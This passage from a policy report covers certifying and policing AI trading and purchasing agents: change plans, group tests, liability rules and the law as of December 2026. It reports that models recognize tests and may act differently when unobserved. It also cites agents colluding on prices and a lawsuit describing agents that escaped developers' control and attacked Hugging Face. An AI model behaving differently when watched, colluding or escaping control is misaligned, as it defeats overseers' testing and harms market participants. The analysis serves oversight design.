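Hall was describing a possible future, since trading firms were then cautious about using neural networks to trade. ESMA's guidance now covers part of the proposal by treating retraining as a reason to retest. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile.

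### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law provides a way to avoid a full review after every update. Since late 2022 it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

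A plan for a purchasing agent might look like this. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Change | Deployer may go ahead if | New certificate needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining | The new version passes 3,000 fresh tests and differs from the certified version in at most 5% of decisions | It fails a test or differs more |
| Memory | The agent passes a weekly test with its current memory | It starts to remember a new kind of information |
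| Instructions | Only products or quantities change | Spending rules or permissions change |
| Provider's model | The deployer tests the new version before using it | The provider switches versions without notice |
| Counterparties | Other agents make up less than 30% of its deals | Their share rises above 30% |

Testers must measure an agent's drift from the certified version rather than from last week's, because small changes add up. If each weekly version differs from the previous one in 2% of decisions, after ten weeks the agent may differ from the certified version in up to 20%. Language models also vary at random, so testers first have to measure how often the certified version makes different decisions when given the same input twice. A drift limit can still miss a rare but disastrous mistake, so the plan also needs tests for failures.

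This approach suits medical devices because one manufacturer usually controls the whole product. With an agent, the provider controls the model while the deployer controls the instructions and memory, so the plan would work only if the provider agreed to give notice of changes or keep old versions available.

Some controls don't need retesting when the agent learns. ESMA expects trading firms to have "hard blocks" that stop any order above a set price, value or volume and that traders cannot override. It wants limits on both the whole order and the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. A similar block on an agent's spending would limit the money lost through a bad decision, though it would not improve the agent's decisions. The block would be ordinary fixed software, so a test of it would stay valid as long as the agent could not change or get around it.

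### Testing agents in groups

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested a whole population of language-model agents together, in a type of auction that economists have long used in experiments with people. Prices moved towards the competitive level less reliably than in the human experiments. Testing each agent alone could not have shown this.

A certifier could test an agent with copies of itself, with agents that run on other models, and with simple programs that cheat or punish cheating. Tran and Yu's results show why the choice of partners matters. They trained one small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. When each model then faced a copy of itself, only the second punished cheating, and only in four of nine training runs. A test that measured only profits would have missed this difference, because both pairs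 earned about the same cartel profits.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents. There are 15,504 ways to choose five agents from 20, so testing each group 3,000 times would take more than 46 million runs. Certifiers would have to test a sample of groups and state on the certificate which agents it covers, and how many. The collusion experiments show that a certificate for two sellers may not apply to five.

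An exchange or marketplace is probably best placed to run such tests, because a deployer rarely has access to its competitors' agents. RTS 6 already allows trading firms to use a test environment that an exchange provides. The operator would have to keep competitors from learning about one another's agents through the tests.

### Agents that recognize a test

All of these tests assume that an agent behaves the same in tests as in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often recognize when they are being tested. Testers cannot count on a model's written reasoning to reveal this because, as Tran and Yu point out, such reasoning need not reflect what drives the model's actions.

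A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but the tester can no longer assume so. If an agent passes 3,000 tests but recognizes 90% of them, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 1%, and those 300 tests may still differ from real work.

Financial stress tests are especially easy for a model to recognize when they replay famous crashes. Some firms in the FCA review test on historical periods of market stress, which may include such crashes. Gemini's response to the 2013 hoax in Wang and Saxena's experiment showed that recognizing an old event can change a model's trades. To make tests harder to recognize, testers can change names, dates and prices, or use recent requests from the agent's real work. They can also run a new version alongside the old one on live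 requests without carrying out the new version's decisions.

In a supervised release, the agent does real work under tight limits. Some of the firms the FCA reviewed start an algorithm with small pilot trades and examine them closely. A deployer could similarly let an agent spend $100 a day at first and raise the limit in stages. The deployer could also compare the agent's live decisions with its test results, since a large gap would suggest that the tests were unrealistic or that the agent had recognized that it was being tested.

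But small trials can miss problems that appear only at scale. An order for ten shares does not move the price, so a pilot would not have revealed the feedback between the mutual fund's sales and trading volume in 2010. An agent might also behave well while its limits are low and differently once they rise, so close checks have to continue at each stage. For irreversible actions, such as disclosing a customer database, even one failure during a trial may be unacceptable.

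## Liability for deployers and access providers

Testing agents and limiting what they can do costs money, and a deployer has little reason to spend it if other people bear the losses when its agent fails. Liability rules can change that by making someone who could have prevented the loss pay for it. The agent can't pay, because it owns nothing a court could take, so lawmakers and courts have to decide which of the people and firms involved should be liable.

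### Who can be liable

If a small firm's agent sends false invoices and collects $50,000 from strangers, the firm may be liable as the wrongdoer, much as an employer is liable for what its staff do at work. The company that sold the agent may face product liability, which makes a seller or manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, often without proof that it was careless. The payment network that carried the $50,000 could have refused the payments, though it neither sent the invoices nor sold a faulty product.

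*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are familiar examples. Kraakman described this liability as a supplement to punishing the wrongdoer directly.

In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) argues that supplementing direct liability with gatekeeper liability is justified only if the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to prove. Gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into stopping their clients' wrongdoing, and they depend on those clients for income. A model provider that charges by use has the same conflict of interest, because it earns more the longer a runaway agent keeps running.

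### The Market Access Rule

The SEC applied this idea to automated trading in Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice called "naked" access. Such a broker might not know what was being traded in its name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If no one notices for two minutes, the program will have sent $720 million of orders.

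Under the rule, a broker with market access has to:

- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit;
- block orders that appear to be mistakes, for example because the price is far from the market's;
- let only authorized people use its trading systems, and send its supervisors immediate reports of completed trades;
- review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

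The checks must run before an order reaches the exchange and be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker can't rely on a customer's promise to run them. The main exception is for a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to run a particular check.

The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before that year's flash crash, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which agreed to pay $12 million for the failures behind its 2012 loss. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The case offers little evidence about policing others, since the software that failed was Knight's own. The penalty was also less than 3% of the $460 million that Knight had already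 lost, so Knight had plenty of reason to be careful without the rule.

A later case involved more harm to other investors. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million after mistaken orders passed through its controls and disrupted the market at least 15 times. Two companies' shares briefly fell by 99% (SEC, *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes*, 2016). Merrill Lynch had limits, but one allowed up to 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, or roughly 63 days' worth of trading. A similar rule for agents would need some standard for how tight a limit has to be. Otherwise, a deployer could comply by setting a spending cap too high to constrain its agent.

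Brokers still often set limits too loosely. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable thresholds among the failures its examiners find, along with reliance on vendors' tools that the broker doesn't understand. Exchanges also still punish violations. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange fined the firm $85,000, partly because it had no adequate system until July 2025 for reviewing traders who overrode warnings.

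The rule lets the SEC penalize a broker for missing or badly designed controls without having to trace any particular investor's loss to those flaws. It doesn't make the broker compensate everyone who loses money.

### Which parties could do the same for agents?

The argument for extending the rule is that a party should be liable as a gatekeeper if it can detect the harm, block it cheaply and pay damages, and if it cannot easily be bypassed. A stockbroker meets all four conditions fairly well. The table gives a judgement of how well each party around an AI agent meets them.

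| Party | Can it detect the harm? | Can it block it cheaply? | Is it hard to bypass? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbroker, for comparison | Yes, for oversized or mispriced orders | Yes, order by order | Yes, only members can reach an exchange | Yes, regulators require capital |
| Deployer | Yes, if it watches | Yes, with a spending cap and a stop | Yes, for its own agent | Large firms can, many individuals can't |
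| Model developer | Partly: it may see a request but not the result | Partly: its filters also refuse harmless requests | No, other models are available | Usually |
| Cloud host | Rarely, because it can't see what the work is for | No, it may cut off unrelated services too | Partly: moving takes time | Usually |
| Payment network | Partly: it sees strange payments but not wrong goods | Yes, payment by payment | Partly: some harm needs no payment | Yes |
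| Marketplace | Mostly: it sees the job, the price and both parties | Yes, deal by deal | Partly: agents can deal directly | Varies |

The deployer passes most of these tests but isn't really a gatekeeper, because its own agent does the harm. It should normally be the first to pay. Of the others, payment networks and marketplaces are the most like brokers. A rule closely modeled on the SEC's could require them to cap each agent's spending and enforce the cap themselves before a transaction goes through.

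A model developer's responsibility depends on whether the harm is recognizable from the request. A request to break into a company's server often is, so the developer could reasonably have a duty to make the model refuse it. A request to buy 500 kg of citric acid looks harmless even if the buyer needed a different grade. For cloud hosts, a duty to act on reports of harmful agents makes more sense than a duty to find them.

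Several parties may pass the test for the same transaction. *Multiple Gatekeepers* notes that legal theory had mostly assumed there was only one. In the false-invoice case, the model developer might have seen the text and the payment network the money, with neither seeing enough to be suspicious. Tuch discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels that would have gatekeepers report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. If the immunity is narrow, reporting only adds to a gatekeeper's burden and may even oblige it to investigate further, but if the immunity is broad, a gatekeeper can report a client and stop checking. Tuch still supports the proposal, and would also encourage gatekeepers working on the same transaction to share information. That addition seems well suited to agents, whose work passes through many firms.

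### Objections

A gatekeeper that pays for the harm but receives only part of the benefit will block too much. Suppose a typical job on a marketplace is worth $20 in total, including the marketplace's $2 fee, and a harmful job causes $1,000 of damage. Refusing a job is worthwhile overall only if the chance of harm is above 2%. But the marketplace risks paying $1,000 to earn $2, so it does better to refuse any job with a chance of harm above 0.2%, and it turns away many jobs that should go ahead.

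The Market Access Rule largely avoids this problem because a broker with reasonable controls isn't penalized for every bad order that gets past them. But the broker has little reason to do more than the rule requires, and victims may receive no compensation under it.

Monitoring has high fixed costs, so requiring it could entrench large providers. A system that costs $2 million a year adds two cents to each transaction on a platform that handles 100 million a year, but $2 on a platform that handles one million. Exempting small platforms would help them compete, but it would also draw harmful agents to them. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, also warns that badly designed duties to police others can give firms "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A deployer that a large payment network cuts off may have no alternative, so it would need a quick way to appeal.

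Once others have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it and so can't act as a gatekeeper. Liability for the developer's own carelessness or for a defective product could still encourage more testing before release. A cloud host also can't control an agent that runs on its owner's computer. But the agent still has to find work and pay for things, which is another reason to place the duty on marketplaces and payment networks.

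**Deployers with few assets.** Suppose a deployer worth $1,000 runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $100,000 of damage, and a $200 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the deployer can lose at most the $1,000 it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 a year and it won't buy the safeguard. This is usually an objection to relying on the deployer's liability alone, and it supports gatekeeper liability, because a marketplace that might have to pay for the damage would demand the safeguard, a deposit or proof of insurance.

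### Harm that no single agent caused

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the "but for" test. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, one fake headline crashed the market in every run with 300 or more agents. If any one of 400 agents were removed, the other 399 would still cause the crash. No single owner would therefore be found to have caused it under this test, even though the market barely moved when there were no agents.

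Shifting the claim from deployers to access providers doesn't necessarily help. If four brokers each serve 100 of the agents, removing one broker's customers leaves 300, and the market still crashes every time. If two brokers each serve 200, the market still crashes in 92% of runs after one broker's customers are removed. Even a developer whose model runs all 400 agents has a defense, since the other models in the experiment also sold on the headline, and the result would have been much the same if the customers had used one of those.

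Whoever posted the fake headline caused the crash under the usual test, but may be anonymous or abroad. If a crash starts with an ordinary large sale, there may be no wrongdoer.

When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, many courts hold both fire-setters liable. Some legal scholars generalize this by asking whether an act was a necessary part of some group of acts that was enough to cause the harm. If a crash needs at least 250 of the 400 agents, each agent belongs to some group of 250 that would have been too small without it, so by this test all 400 owners helped cause the crash.

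But an owner whose agent causes losses by selling on apparently bad news has generally broken no duty to other investors, who can't normally sue just because someone's selling lowered the price. The existing broker rule wouldn't catch the orders either, because each was for 300 shares worth about $30,000, and no broker would treat an order that size as a mistake.

A regulator could create the missing duty, for instance by requiring every trading agent to have the automatic freeze that worked in the simulation. It could then penalize an owner or broker for not having one, without proving that the agent affected the outcome. I would not expect the penalty to compensate investors who lost money, so they would still need another source of payment.

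### Shared liability, levies and insurance

Suppose a crash of this kind would cost other investors $2 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a freeze costs each of the 400 owners $50 a year. Freezes for all the owners would cost $20,000 a year and prevent an expected annual loss of $40,000, so they are worth having. But under the but-for test no owner expects to pay damages, so none has a reason to buy a freeze.

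Shared liability could divide the loss equally among the owners whose agents sold without a freeze. Each would owe $5,000 after a crash, or $100 a year on average, which is more than the freeze costs. California's courts have divided liability among drug makers by market share when victims couldn't tell whose product had harmed them. But somebody would have to identify 400 owners and collect from each. If the law instead let victims claim the whole $2 million from any one defendant, they would sue the richest, probably a broker.

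The regulator could collect the money in advance by charging a levy of $100 a year for each agent without a freeze and putting the proceeds into a compensation fund. Nobody would later need to prove anything about a particular agent. The rate is hard to set, however. In the simulation, going from 100 agents to 200 made a crash far more likely, while going from 300 to 400 made no difference. A levy based on the risk each extra agent adds would therefore fall to almost nothing in the most dangerous market. Charging every agent an average share of the total risk is cruder but avoids this problem.

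Compulsory insurance can cover losses that deployers lack the assets to pay, and insurers can require safeguards. It works best when failures are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 insured agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $10,000 loss. If they fail independently, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20, so $200,000 usually covers them. If they all share one flaw and fail together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 million.

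Insurers would probably cap or exclude losses from crashes that many agents cause together. In the US nuclear industry, each operator buys insurance up to a limit, and all of them contribute if an accident at any plant costs more. A similar pool for agents could cover these losses, and it would also give large deployers a reason to care about one another's safeguards. Insurance looks most useful for separate mistakes, such as a wrong purchase, while crashes involving many agents call for required safeguards and a common fund.

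### The law in December 2026

No general law yet makes access providers gatekeepers for AI agents. The existing rules cover parts of the problem.

**Contracts.** Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the agents' actions. A deployer therefore can't escape a deal just by showing that its agent made it without human involvement. Section 10 lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program undo the result in some circumstances, for example if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. It gives no matching right to a deployer whose program made the mistake, although the ordinary law of mistake may help.

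**EU product liability.** The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. While a manufacturer controls the software, it can also be liable for faulty updates and for missing security updates, which matters for agents that change after sale.

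The directive will cover few of the losses in an agent economy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by their own agents. Inside Privacy notes that claims under the directive can include psychological harm and property damage of any amount. But property used only for business is excluded, so a bakery whose purchasing agent ordered the wrong ingredient couldn't claim for spoiled stock.

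The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with fault-based claims by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with European Parliament member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

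**California's suit against OpenAI.** On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so the case concerns its own conduct rather than a gatekeeper's.

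The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. The state wants restitution, the surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

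Florida's June suit against OpenAI may do more to clarify product law. It includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, so a court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

**Brokers and trading agents.** Robinhood says in its terms that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the outside agents its customers connect, and that customers bear all the risk of the agents' trades (Miczulski, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*). Coinbase lets customers set limits on trade size and spending. In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, what liability the agent's developer has, and when that developer must register as a broker or adviser. They requested answers by 31 July, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent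 About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August.

The Market Access Rule makes no exception for orders that an AI agent chose, so it seems clear that whichever broker sends them to an exchange must run the checks the rule requires, whatever its customer terms say. FINRA also holds firms responsible for supervising their AI-driven activities, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*. It is less clear who is responsible for supervising an agent that the customer brings.

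**UK payments.** Breeden noted that the Bank of England and the FCA are exploring new accountability arrangements with a group of outside experts. The FCA's chief executive said in June that accountability must remain clear but that "Legislation will never keep up", according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. UK banks generally have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorize. A customer who tells an agent to "refill my fridge" has authorized some spending, and the Treasury's planned consultation will have to address what happens when the agent spends far more than the customer intended.
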